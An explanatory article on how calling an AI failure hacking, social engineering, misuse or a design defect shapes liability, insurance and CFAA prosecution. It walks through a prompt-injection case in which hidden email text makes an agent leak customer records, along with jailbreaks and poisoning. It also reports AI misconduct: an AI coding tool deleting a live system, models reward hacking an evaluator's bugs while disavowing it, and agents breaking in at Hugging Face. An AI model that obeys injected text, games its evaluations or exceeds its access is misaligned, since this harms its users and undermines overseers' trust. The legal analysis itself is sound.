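# Hacking, manipulation, misuse or defect: how the name given to an AI failure affects liability and regulation

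## What does it mean to call an AI failure hacking, manipulation, misuse or a defect?

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes harm, the company that made it may say that hackers attacked it, that someone tricked it, or that a customer used it wrongly. The injured person may say that the product was badly designed. Journalists and regulators choose their own words. Four labels recur in these descriptions: hacking, manipulation, misuse and defect.

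Intrusion, the core of what the law calls hacking, means getting into a computer system, or part of one, without permission. Social engineering means deceiving a person into doing something, without breaking any technical barrier, as when a fraudster phones and pretends to be from the bank. Security engineers now also apply the term to AI systems. User misuse means using a product against its instructions, terms or purpose, and makers cite it to reduce or avoid liability. A design defect is a design flaw that makes a product less safe than the law requires.

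The label given to an AI failure can affect who pays, whom the state prosecutes, whether anyone fixes the weakness and which regulator steps in. It can also have no effect, because courts and agencies often decide on the facts rather than the label. Telling these cases apart takes some care.

### One leak, four descriptions

Suppose an office-supplies wholesaler buys an email assistant from a software company. The assistant is an AI agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions to complete a task. It reads incoming mail, looks things up in the customer database and sends replies. A stranger emails the wholesaler what looks like a routine question about a delivery. The email also contains instructions, typed under the signature in white letters on a white background, to collect the customer records and forward them to an outside address. When a sales clerk tells the assistant to clear the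 inbox, it follows the hidden instructions and sends 4,000 customer records to the stranger.

Calling this an intrusion focuses attention on the sender, who used the assistant to obtain records that the wholesaler never agreed to release. The label is an awkward fit because the sender never logged in to anything and only sent an email, which anyone may do.

Social engineering is also a natural description, since a human clerk might have fallen for a better-written version of the same message. This description draws attention to the deceived system. But nobody can sue or prosecute software, so it leaves open who is responsible for the assistant being so easy to deceive. A listener may well conclude that nobody is, because people fall for scams all the time.

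The software company might focus instead on the clerk, who gave a broad instruction to a tool with access to the whole database. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections*, a guide for users of its products, advises giving an agent access only to the data it needs and avoiding very broad instructions about email. If the assistant came with similar advice, the clerk's conduct looks more like user misuse.

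The wholesaler's lawyer would answer that an email assistant is meant to clear an inbox, and would call the failure a design defect. On this view, the maker is at fault because it sold a product that could not tell a customer's question from an instruction and could send records to an unknown address without asking anyone.

All four accounts rest on the same facts and can all be true at once. The sender can be a criminal, the clerk can be careless and the product can be defective, and many courts can divide the damages among the parties at fault. Companies still tend to pick one account in their public statements.

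### Labels that companies have chosen

In March 2016, Microsoft's Twitter chatbot Tay began posting racist messages within a day of its launch. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that it said had exploited a vulnerability in the bot.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used several labels for its chatbot Grok in the course of 2025. In May, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball and taxes. xAI attributed this to an "unauthorized modification" of Grok's instructions, according to the statement printed in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), and Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quoted the company as adding that its code review process "was circumvented". This is the vocabulary of intrusion, although the promised remedy was a check on xAI's own employees.

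In July Grok praised Hitler. Musk wrote on 9 July that it had been "too eager to please and be manipulated" (Axios, *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender*, 2025; Czopek, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, 2025). Two days later xAI described something much closer to a defect. It traced the posts to its own update of 7 July, which had brought back "deprecated code" and left Grok prone to echo extremist posts for 16 hours (Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, 2025). Both accounts can be true, since bad instructions can make a chatbot easier to manipulate. But Musk's account draws attention to users, while xAI's draws attention to its release process and explains more, because some of the Nazi references were unprompted. In November, when Grok was ranking Musk above various athletes and Jesus Christ, Musk returned to the first kind of explanation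 and blamed "adversarial prompting" (Engadget, *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*).

An outage at Amazon was labelled both a user error and an AI malfunction. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that engineers at Amazon's cloud division had let the company's AI coding tool, Kiro, make changes to a customer-facing system. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, the tool chose to "delete and recreate" part of the system, and a 13-hour interruption followed. Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and that any developer tool or manual action could have produced the same result. OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an entry in an incident database, classed the event as a malfunction of the AI system. The entry is machine-written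 and does not represent the OECD's official view, so it is weak evidence about the cause. The two labels may both be right, if someone gave the tool too much access and the tool then did something drastic with it. Amazon both made and used the tool, so calling the cause "user error" moved the blame from a product it sells to an engineer it employs.

Fortune (2026) described a smaller sign that Amazon cared about the wording. An internal document on a "trend of incidents" originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, but according to CNBC the reference was gone by the time staff met to discuss it.

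### The technical vocabulary

The trick in the wholesaler's case is called prompt injection. Someone places instructions in material that an AI system reads, and the system follows them. It also works outside thought experiments. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. The email, disguised as a follow-up about restructuring, claimed that the reader's assistant had "full authorization" to process employee profiles and asked the assistant to submit an employee's name and address to what it called a compliance system. In testing, the attack succeeded half the time when the user had asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails.

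Specialists disagree about what kind of thing prompt injection is. OpenAI calls it "a type of social engineering attack", a comparison that The Decoder, a technology news site, has called misleading. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C treats it as a class of vulnerability and contrasts it with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into, say, a web form, and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by writing queries that keep data and commands apart. A language model offers no such separation, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whether that text came from its owner or from a stranger. Prompt injection may therefore never be completely preventable, and David C proposes the term "inherently confusable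 deputy" for a component with high privileges that an outsider can induce to use them on the outsider's behalf.

The two camps give much the same engineering advice: assume that some attacks will succeed, and limit what the system can then do. David C passes on the rule that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, the wholesaler's assistant could not have opened the customer database while handling a stranger's email. The choice between "social engineering" and "vulnerability" seems to matter little, at least for the design of defences.

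A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent. It differs from prompt injection, in which a third party rather than the user tricks the model. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) tests a system with a plain hazardous request and then with the same request in an adversarial form, such as role-play or code. It counts only the loss of safety between the two as the effect of a jailbreak. This distinction bears on blame, because a company that says users "jailbroke" its chatbot is claiming that they needed a trick, and if the plain request would have worked, the safeguards were poor.

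Misalignment is behaviour by an AI system that departs from what its developer intended. It includes failures that need no outside attacker, such as the break-in by OpenAI's agents at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. None of the four labels fits such failures well.

Researchers use "reward hacking" to describe a system that learns in training to raise its score without achieving the goal that the score imperfectly measures. It is not a legal term, and the behaviour need not involve hacking in the legal sense. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) recounts a harmless instance at OpenAI, where a flawed scoring model gave higher marks to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and several models became fixated on them. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes instances that look more like cheating, in which models exploited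 bugs in the evaluator's scoring code to get impossibly high results, although the same models disavowed such strategies when asked. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) stresses that the term covers distinct mechanisms, some of which require no malicious agent. A model that games a test inside an environment its evaluators gave it has not entered anyone's computer without permission, but the same behaviour might also be an intrusion if the scoring code sits on a machine the model had no permission to enter.

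"Manipulation" has a different problem because it can mean opposite things. Musk used the word for people deceiving an AI system, while others use it for an AI system deceiving or pressuring people, such as a chatbot that talks a lonely user into spending money. The maker can present itself as a victim of the first kind of manipulation but is the likely defendant in a case about the second.

### The legal concepts behind the labels

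To prove a crime, a prosecutor normally has to show both an act and a mental element, meaning the intention, knowledge or recklessness that the offence requires. The main US federal law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), and much of it applies only to someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation or goes beyond the access they have. The basic offence in the UK's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 requires an intention to secure access and knowledge that the access is unauthorised. The stranger who wrote to the wholesaler clearly had the intention. The clerk did not, the assistant is not a person in law, and the software company was at worst careless. Calling the incident an intrusion therefore leaves a single suspect, who may be abroad and using a false name, and this is one reason why victims look to civil law.

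Most civil claims of this kind begin with negligence. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person in the same position would have, and thereby caused the harm. The wholesaler would ask whether the software company tested the assistant against hidden instructions before the sale, and what it did with the results.

Under strict product liability, a maker is liable if a defective product injures someone, even if the maker was careful. For design defects, US courts commonly ask whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk. The second test uses much of the same reasoning as negligence. Under it, the software company could argue that no known technique stops prompt injection completely, and cite David C in support. The wholesaler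 could answer that the alternative design need not be a perfect model. OpenAI describes a safeguard in ChatGPT that detects when information from a conversation is about to go to a third party, and then either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transfer. A similar safeguard would probably have stopped the leak. However, strict liability developed around bodily injury and property damage, so the wholesaler would have difficulty applying it to leaked records.

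Liability also depends on foreseeability and intervening cause. A harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have expected that kind of harm. An intervening cause is a later act, often by someone else, that may break the legal link between the defendant's fault and the harm. The software company would argue that the stranger's crime was such an act, but a crime does not always break the link. A hotel that leaves its guests' room keys on an unattended desk cannot easily blame the thief alone, because the risk of theft is what made leaving them there careless. Vendors have published so many warnings about prompt injection that a maker would now struggle to argue that this kind of attack was unforeseeable. Similarly, courts are generally less willing to excuse a maker when it could have predicted a customer's misuse.

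### Three ways a label can matter

A label can match an element of a statute, such as "without authorization" in the CFAA or a reportable event listed in an incident-reporting law. When it does, the classification decides the case. A judge deciding whether the stranger gained unauthorised access will look at what the stranger did and what the statute means, regardless of whether the software company's press release called it a hack.

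A label can also affect how the parties plead and defend a case. If the wholesaler pleads a design defect, its lawyers will demand test results and design documents and call experts on alternative designs. If the software company answers that the user misused the product, the argument moves to the manual, the terms of service and what the clerk typed. The court therefore hears a different selection of facts about the same failure. Public statements can also be used in litigation. If a company's owner has said that its chatbot was too eager to be manipulated, future claimants can quote that statement when they argue that the chatbot was badly designed.

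A label can also influence people with discretion: a prosecutor deciding whether to bring charges, an official choosing which complaint to pursue, a juror judging what was reasonable, or an engineer sorting reports of flaws. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a vulnerability as a weakness or flaw that a malicious actor could exploit to cause harm, and the wholesaler's assistant plainly has one. But in practice, a weakness gets a record and a fix only if a security team accepts it as a vulnerability. An engineer who thinks of the leak as a confused deputy will probably open a ticket, while one who thinks of it as a scam that happened to fool a machine may close the report and suggest that customers take more care with their email.

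## Did the line between hacking and trickery change outcomes before AI?

Courts argued about the difference between hacking and trickery long before anyone sold AI agents. Some cases were about computer fraud insurance, and others were about people who took money from a machine by using it in ways its programming allowed.

### Deceived employees and computer fraud insurance

Many businesses buy crime insurance, which often includes cover for "computer fraud". In the 2010s, thieves increasingly emailed staff, posing as suppliers or executives, and asked them to send money to a new account. When the victims claimed, insurers argued that computer fraud meant hacking and that no hacking had occurred.

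In *Apache Corporation v. Great American Insurance Company* (2016), the Fifth Circuit ruled for the insurer. In March 2013 someone phoned an employee of the oil company Apache, claimed to represent Petrofac, one of Apache's suppliers, and asked Apache to pay Petrofac's bills into a different account. The employee asked for the request on letterhead. A week later a letter arrived by email from a domain that differed from Petrofac's by three letters. An Apache employee checked it by calling the phone number on the forged letterhead, a colleague approved the change, and Apache sent about $7 million to the thieves. It recovered much of this and put its loss at about $2.4 million, before a $1 million deductible.

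Apache's policy covered loss "resulting directly from the use of any computer to fraudulently cause a transfer". The trial judge found for Apache and thought that a policy limited to hacking would be "pointless". The Fifth Circuit reversed, calling the email "merely incidental" to a transfer that Apache had authorised, after its own flawed checks, to pay genuine invoices. Almost every fraud now involves some electronic message, so the court feared that a broader reading would turn the clause into general fraud insurance.

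Two years later the Sixth Circuit read almost the same words the other way. A thief had intercepted an email from American Tooling Center, a Michigan manufacturer, to a Chinese supplier. Posing as the supplier's employee, the thief persuaded the company to wire about $834,000 to new accounts. The company's insurer, Travelers, had defined computer fraud as the use of any computer "to fraudulently cause a transfer" of money. Moore (2018), in *American Tooling Center, Inc. v. Travelers Casualty and Surety Company of America*, wrote for the court that this definition did not require anyone to gain access to the victim's computer, and that Travelers could have limited it to hacking. Travelers also argued that the company had owed the money to its supplier anyway. The judge replied that if a thief snatches five dollars from Alex as she is about to repay Blair, Alex has still lost five dollars.

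The policy in the Second Circuit's *Medidata Solutions Inc. v. Federal Insurance Company* (2018) was worded differently, covering losses from the "entry of Data into" a computer system or a change to its data elements. Medidata, which makes software for clinical trials, conceded that no hacking had occurred. Thieves had sent its staff emails containing code that made the messages appear to come from a senior colleague, and the staff wired the money the same day. The court held that the code was a fraudulent entry of data, and that it had changed a data element by altering the displayed sender. It also held that the employees' part in the transfer did not break the causal link, because they believed they were following a superior's orders. The loss was $4.8 million, according to the law firm Hunton, and with interest the insurer had to pay about $5.84 million.

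The insurers were trying to read "hacking" into clauses that did not contain the word, so the word itself did not decide these cases. The wording of the clauses cannot fully explain the different results either, because Apache and American Tooling had nearly the same clause. The results differed partly because Apache's thieves began with a phone call and the company made another to check, whereas American Tooling's thief worked by email throughout. Still, American Tooling's staff also went through several steps of review and approval before each payment. The bigger difference seems to be how much human activity each court would accept between the email and a "direct" loss. The Fifth Circuit was also applying Texas law, which favours agreement with courts elsewhere, and most of the decisions cited to it at the time favoured insurers.

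An Eleventh Circuit case from May 2018, which Moore discusses, supports this reading. Thieves had manipulated a company's computer system into redeeming the same prepaid debit card credit twice. The court accepted that this was computer fraud, but held that the insurer did not have to pay because the loss had not resulted "directly" from the fraud. The company had kept control of the money until the thieves spent it and a third party deducted the purchases from its account.

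These decisions also differ in their force as precedent. The Medidata ruling is a summary order without precedential effect, and the Fifth Circuit did not publish its Apache opinion as precedent. Only American Tooling is a full precedent, and it interprets Michigan law. Insurance Journal's *Impact of Court Ruling Chubb Unit’s Crime Policy Covers ‘Spoofed’ Wire Transfer* (2018) reported a lawyer's view that the facts and wording in Medidata might limit its effect on later claims.

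### How insurers made the label count

Before the 2018 rulings, insurers had begun offering social engineering fraud endorsements, which are additions to a standard policy. An article on the legal news site Mondaq described their "widespread introduction" when the Apache decision came out. These endorsements typically cover losses when an employee sends money in response to a false instruction, but with a much lower limit than the cover for computer fraud. Many also require staff to confirm any change of bank details by calling a phone number already on file, which Apache's employee did not do.

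These endorsements turned "social engineering fraud" from a loose description into a contract term with its own coverage limit. In *Mississippi Silicon Holdings v. Axis Insurance* (2021), a manufacturer had wired just over $1 million to a thief posing as a supplier. Its policy covered up to $1 million for computer transfer fraud but only $100,000 for social engineering fraud. The Fifth Circuit allowed only the smaller sum because the computer fraud clause required a transfer made without the company's knowledge or consent, and three employees had approved this transfer.

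Travelers, which had lost to American Tooling, won a similar case in Minnesota in 2022. Its newer policy defined computer fraud and social engineering fraud separately so that a loss could not be both. The customer, SJ Computers, had lost nearly $600,000 and first reported the loss as social engineering fraud. It then argued that the loss was computer fraud, which had a limit ten times higher. The judge applied the policy's definitions and ruled that the loss was social engineering fraud, with a limit of $100,000.

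The classification determined the payout in both cases because the insurers had defined the terms in advance and the judges compared the employees' actions with those definitions. The customer's wording on the claim form would not have mattered if the policy had said something else.

### People who beat a machine by its own rules

In 2009 John Kane found a fault in a common model of video poker machine. If he won at a low stake and then changed games and stakes in a certain order, the machine paid out the old win again at the higher stake. He and a friend, Andre Nestor, collected hundreds of thousands of dollars from casinos without tampering with anything. In 2011 federal prosecutors charged both men with wire fraud offences and, under the CFAA, with exceeding their authorised access to the machines. The defence replied that the two had only pressed buttons any player was free to press.

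In 2012 the Ninth Circuit adopted a narrow reading of the CFAA's access test in an unrelated case, and a magistrate judge recommended dismissing the hacking count against Kane and Nestor. Prosecutors dropped that count in 2013 and the wire fraud charge later that year. The hacking charge failed because of how the statute was read, but the case offers little guidance on trickery because no court decided whether a player can defraud a casino by pressing permitted buttons.

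A much larger case, involving the cryptocurrency platform Mango Markets, came closer to answering the question. Users could borrow against their holdings on the platform, and software calculated what those holdings were worth. In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg traded with himself to inflate the price of the platform's own token, MNGO. He then used his MNGO position as collateral to withdraw about $110 million of other people's cryptocurrency. Eisenberg called this a "successful and legal trading strategy". In 2024 a jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities market manipulation and wire fraud, as the Justice Department announced.

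Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three convictions in May 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) reported that he vacated two of them, leaving prosecutors to decide whether to retry those charges, and acquitted Eisenberg of the third. He vacated the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought the charges in the wrong district. Only the wire fraud acquittal concerned what Eisenberg had told the platform.

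On that charge, prosecutors said that Eisenberg had lied by pressing a button marked "borrow" with no intention of repaying. The judge found no evidence that borrowing on Mango Markets involved any duty to repay, so the button's label did not decide the case. The platform had no terms of service, and the button could just as well have said "access collateral". Eisenberg had not misstated the value of his collateral either, because the software had measured it.

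The government has appealed the acquittal, and the appeal appears to be undecided. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* describes the brief that prosecutors filed on 22 December 2025. They argue that "borrow" ordinarily implies an intention to repay, and that the platform's user guide required borrowers to pay interest and keep a "Health Ratio" above zero until they repaid. They also argue that the algorithm did not differ meaningfully from the software banks use to approve loans, and that humans could change or pause it. The point about the user guide looks like their best one, since it concerns evidence they believe the trial judge ignored.

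The acquittal was a rare but narrow courtroom victory for supporters of the theory that "code is law", who hold that anything a blockchain program allows is permissible. The law firm WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that the judge did not accept this kind of argument for Eisenberg's alleged manipulation of MNGO prices on other trading platforms, where what Mango's software permitted was irrelevant. Other defendants have nevertheless cited the acquittal. James Peraire-Bueno and his brother are accused of luring automated trading programs with bait transactions. According to DL News' *Court dispatch*, a lawyer for James relied on the acquittal to argue that a proposed transaction carries no promise about the order in which transactions will run.

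Jonathan Spalletta, a cybersecurity consultant accused by prosecutors of stealing more than $53 million from the crypto exchange Uranium Finance, had less success with a defence of this type. In July 2026 he argued that he had done nothing malicious with the exchange's code (Law360, *No Hack Involved In Alleged $53M Crypto Heist, Judge Hears*). At the trial in October his lawyer told the jury that the exchange had suffered no "damage", which Law360's *Uranium Heist Didn't 'Damage' Crypto Exchange, Jury Hears* describes as an argument against the computer fraud charge. The CFAA's definition of damage is broader than the everyday sense of breaking something, because it covers anything that compromises the integrity of data, software or systems, or makes them less available. After about two hours (Law360, *Cyber Consultant Convicted Of $53M Uranium Finance Heist*), the jury convicted him of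 computer fraud and money laundering (McClallen, 2026, *Maryland Man Convicted of $50M Crypto Heist That Funded Black Lotus Card Habit*).

Juries do not give reasons, so we cannot tell from the verdict which argument failed. But the two men faced different charges. To convict Eisenberg of wire fraud, prosecutors had to prove he made a false statement, which a charge of damaging a computer does not require. Their choice of statute probably mattered more than whether anyone called the conduct a hack.

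### Can anyone deceive a machine?

Until 2007, English law had difficulty treating trickery against a machine as fraud. Its main fraud offences required deception, and a judge had explained in 1903 that to deceive is to induce a man to believe something false. A machine has no beliefs, and as late as 2004 the High Court, in *Re Holmes*, described the prevailing opinion as being that nobody could deceive a machine in law.

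The rule that a machine cannot be deceived rarely helped people who took goods, because prosecutors could charge them with theft instead. In *R v Hands* (1887), the court upheld a larceny conviction for getting cigarettes out of a vending machine with a brass disc in place of a coin. The rule did change outcomes for services, which cannot be stolen. Someone who typed another person's card details into a website to buy a subscription might have committed no deception offence if the whole process was automatic, but could have committed one if a clerk had read the same details. This difference had little to do with how dishonest the customer was.

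Parliament closed the gap by changing what prosecutors had to prove. Under section 2 of the Fraud Act 2006, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation in order to make a gain or cause a loss, whether or not anyone believes it. Section 2(5) adds that a person can make a representation by submitting it to a system or device designed to receive, convey or respond to communications, "with or without human intervention". Section 11 creates a separate offence of obtaining services dishonestly, which requires no representation.

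The official notes to the Act illustrate section 2(5) with a number typed into a card payment machine, but the subsection also seems to fit an AI agent well. An email that falsely announces a supplier's new bank details is a false representation whether a clerk or an agent processes it. A hidden command simply to pay a certain account is a harder case, because a command asserts nothing, although it may imply that the sender has authority to give it. The Act also counts only gains and losses of money or other property, and English criminal law does not treat confidential information as property. The stranger who obtained the wholesaler's customer records might therefore escape a fraud charge, unless the plan was to make money from them.

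Section 2(5) would not have settled the Eisenberg case, because the prosecution would still have needed a false representation. The trial judge objected that Eisenberg had not made one.

### Insurance when the deceived party is an AI system

Insurance policies can contain a similar gap. No court appears yet to have ruled on whether tricking an AI agent into making a payment is computer fraud or social engineering fraud under a crime policy. Insurers' new wording for AI mostly does not address the question. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, which cover claims by injured third parties. The exclusions apply to injury or damage arising out of generative AI whatever the cause of the failure, so an insurer that uses them need not show whether someone hacked the system, tricked it or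 built it badly. Coalition, a cyber insurer, by contrast, expressly covered security failures caused by AI and payment instructions sent by deepfake in 2024. The deepfake wording applies when thieves use AI to deceive people, and does not clearly extend to thieves who deceive a customer's AI.

Suppose the wholesaler lets its assistant pay bills, and a hidden instruction causes it to send $500,000 to a thief. Under Apache's old clause, the wholesaler would have a better argument than Apache had, because no employee made a call or approved anything between the email and the transfer. Cover under the newer policies is less certain. A clause that requires an employee to have relied on a false instruction does not obviously apply, because no employee did. A clause like Mississippi Silicon's, which covers transfers made without the company's knowledge or consent, looks more promising, because nobody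 at the wholesaler knew about the payment. The insurer would reply that the wholesaler consented when it gave the assistant authority to pay bills. If that argument succeeded, the loss would not be covered as hacking, and the wholesaler would also have lost its cover for deceived employees by automating the job.

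## Is tricking an AI system hacking?

Prosecutors must use the definition of hacking set by legislators, while insurers can write their own. In the United States, the prosecutor's definition usually comes from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress wrote with break-ins in mind. Many attacks on AI systems involve no break-in in the ordinary sense. The attacker gives the system a kind of input it is built to accept, and the system does something its owner did not want.

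### What the CFAA forbids

Two CFAA offences matter most here. A person commits the access offence by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or by exceeding the access they have, and obtaining information as a result. A person commits the damage offence by knowingly transmitting "a program, information, code, or command" and so intentionally causing damage without authorisation. Damage means impairment to the integrity or availability of data or systems, as it did at Spalletta's trial. Both offences apply only to a "protected computer", which courts have read to include almost anything with an internet connection. Victims can also sue, generally if they have lost at least $5,000.

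For years, courts disagreed about when someone with permission to use a computer exceeds that permission. In *Van Buren v. United States*, a police officer had searched an official database to sell information, although the rules allowed searches only for work. The Supreme Court held by six votes to three in June 2021 that this did not violate the CFAA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021).

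The Court called its test a "gates-up-or-down inquiry". The test is whether a person can get into a computer and, once inside, whether they can get into a particular area, such as a file, folder or database. The officer's motive was irrelevant because the database was open to him. Kerr (2021), in *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren*, welcomed the decision for treating the CFAA as a law against trespass, but noted that the Court had not fully explained what counts as a closed gate. One footnote points towards authentication, such as a password check. In another, the Court left open whether a contract or policy can also close a gate. The digital rights group EFF doubts that companies can easily close one by cleverly drafting their terms of service.

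### Stop signs, make-up and skateboards

Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) asked how the CFAA would apply to people who mislead a machine without breaking into it. Their paper, *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, appeared three years before Van Buren. In one hypothetical case, the founder of a driverless car company defaces stop signs near a competitor's plant so that the competitor's cars read them as speed limits, and someone is injured. In another, a shoplifter wears make-up that leads a store's facial recognition system to take her for someone else, while the human staff notice nothing odd. In a third, teenagers send a lender's training system thousands of pictures of skateboarders marked "risk averse". One of the teenagers, whose social media page is full of skateboarding, then gets a loan and defaults.

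A prosecutor could argue that the founder transmitted "information" to the cars through the signs and so caused damage. If the founder had caused the same crash by breaking in and altering the cars' software, the CFAA would almost certainly apply. The founder's lawyer could answer that nobody bypassed any security, that defacing a sign is not much like sending code, and that the cars' detectors were working normally. Calo and colleagues thought the two arguments were about equally strong. They compared the teenagers to John Kane, the video poker player, who had also done only what the machine allowed.

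They saw dangers in either answer. If defacing the sign is hacking, it is hard to explain why wearing the make-up is not, and a prosecutor could then charge someone who wears it at an airport to avoid government cameras. Researchers who test AI systems for flaws would also have reason to fear legal action. But if misleading a machine is not hacking, companies may have less reason to build machines that are hard to mislead. The CFAA imposes no liability on the makers of vulnerable products. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) does pursue companies with poor security, but its cases have assumed that poor security means vulnerability to break-ins.

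Calo and colleagues suggested that the FTC could treat poor resistance to known tricks as an unfair practice without deciding whether tricking is hacking. This seems sensible, because the reasons for punishing an attacker have little to do with the reasons for making a manufacturer test its product. The company that sold the wholesaler its email assistant could have been careless even if the stranger committed no crime.

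### An attack-by-attack analysis

In *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020) examined each type of attack separately. They imagined a paying customer of an online image recognition service who can send queries and see the answers but knows nothing about the model's internals. The customer's contract resembles Google's terms for developers.

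Appeals courts were then split on the access offence. Three of them, including the Ninth Circuit, required a user to get past a technical barrier. Four, including the Fifth Circuit, also counted access for an improper purpose, which usually meant breaking an agreement or policy. Siva Kumar and colleagues reached these conclusions:

| What the attacker does | Access offence, narrow reading | Access offence, broad reading | Damage offence |
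|---|---|---|---|
| Alters a query to get a wrong answer (evasion) | No | No | No |
| Infers private features of the training data (model inversion) | No | Possible | No |
| Works out whether a record was in the training data (membership inference) | No | Possible | No |
| Copies the model by studying its answers (model stealing) | No | Possible | No |
| Gets the model to perform a different task (reprogramming) | No | Yes | Yes |
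| Corrupts the training data (poisoning) | No | Possible | Yes |
| Tampers with a model before users download it (supply chain attack) | Yes | Yes | Possible |
| Exploits ordinary bugs in the surrounding software | Yes | Yes | Yes |

On the narrow reading, a customer who only sends inputs to the model never commits the access offence, however harmful the result. Whether the customer commits the damage offence is harder to predict. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its conversations, so Siva Kumar and colleagues use it as their example of poisoning. They conclude that poisoning a system very likely impairs its integrity. If they are right, Microsoft had some legal basis for saying that Tay was attacked, even though the users had only posted messages to a bot built to receive them.

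Their line between evasion and reprogramming is harder to defend. They argue that evasion causes no damage because the data and the system remain complete and usable. But this also seems true of one of their reprogramming examples, in which researchers got an image classifier to count squares, since it could presumably still classify images for everyone else. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018), an earlier paper with the same lead author, suggested that even evasion might count as damage. If someone fooled a bank's system with an altered image, a prosecutor could argue that the image is code and that the bank's financial loss is damage. The statutory definition of damage makes this doubtful, since losing money does not impair data or a system.

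Siva Kumar and colleagues correctly predicted that the Supreme Court would read the CFAA narrowly in Van Buren. Most of the "broad reading" column is now obsolete, because breaching terms of service is no longer enough to violate the Act unless a later court relies on the decision's footnote about contracts and policies. The case did not concern the damage offence, so the uncertainties in the last column remain. Siva Kumar and colleagues also expected a narrow reading to improve security in the long run, since companies that could not threaten their customers with the CFAA would have to build better technical barriers.

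### Jailbreaks by account holders

Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot from their own account already has permission to send it prompts. In the terms of *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026), the system has authenticated the user, and the problem is what the user asks for. Whether the access offence applies therefore depends on whether a model's refusal counts as a denial of access.

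Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, argues that tricking an AI system is hacking. Developers use code to restrict what a model will produce, so a user who deliberately gets past the restriction has bypassed a gate, much like an attacker who uses SQL injection to reach restricted records. Kilovaty adds that the user obtains information even if the model generates it in response to the prompt. The prompt may also reveal the user's intent, for example if it ends in a string of odd characters that serves only to defeat the safeguards.

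*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) finds it "a stretch" to call tricking an AI system hacking, because the user only asks questions that the model will answer against its maker's wishes, without breaking any code or faking a password. The paper applies similar reasoning to people who retrain a downloadable model to remove its safeguards, because the maker has already given them access to the whole model.

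The sceptical position fits Van Buren better. The Supreme Court asked whether an area of the computer was off limits, and instructions for making a bomb are not in any area of the computer until the model writes them. SQL injection, by contrast, can retrieve records that already exist in a restricted part of a database. Kilovaty also acknowledges a difficulty from Kerr's work, which distinguishes real barriers from mere "speed bumps". A safeguard that users can defeat by rephrasing a question looks like a speed bump. Kilovaty answers that courts may have to consider the user's intent and the danger of the output instead, but doing so would turn a law against trespass into a law about content.

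A jailbreak would come closer to the access offence if it made a chatbot output stored data, such as another customer's files. A prosecutor could also charge the damage offence and compare the jailbreak to reprogramming, since both make a model do what its maker did not intend. The defence would compare it to evasion and would probably have the better argument, because the chatbot works as before for other users.

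### Instructions planted by an outsider

The stranger who emailed the wholesaler had no account and no permission to see customer records. This sounds more like hacking than a jailbreak does, but the stranger never entered the wholesaler's system either. In *Ignore Prior Instructions* (2026), Khanna, a Cornell undergraduate, concludes that such attacks fall into a gap left by Van Buren, because the agent gets through every access check with its own valid credentials. Khanna wants Congress to extend the CFAA to cases where someone makes an authorised system act outside its user's objectives.

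Khanna may concede too much. The customer database was off limits to the stranger, but the stranger obtained its contents. A court could treat the assistant as the stranger's instrument and hold that the stranger accessed the database through it. SQL injection is also a closer comparison here than it is for jailbreaks, because that attacker also types into a public form and gets back records from behind a barrier. Amazon v. Perplexity gives some support for attributing an AI system's access to a person. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the Ninth Circuit attributed an agent's access to the user who had given it the task. However, the wholesaler's clerk had also given the assistant a task, so a court would still have to decide whose access it was.

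Whether the damage offence applies depends on what the hidden instructions do. The attacks Khanna lists include instructions to leak credentials, make a $5,000 payment and delete backups. Deleting backups plainly makes data less available. Copying 4,000 customer records leaves them complete and usable, so the wholesaler's leak fits the definition of damage poorly, even though it might be the more serious loss. Khanna also questions whether ordinary language counts as "a program, information, code, or command". This looks like a smaller obstacle, because an email almost certainly counts as information.

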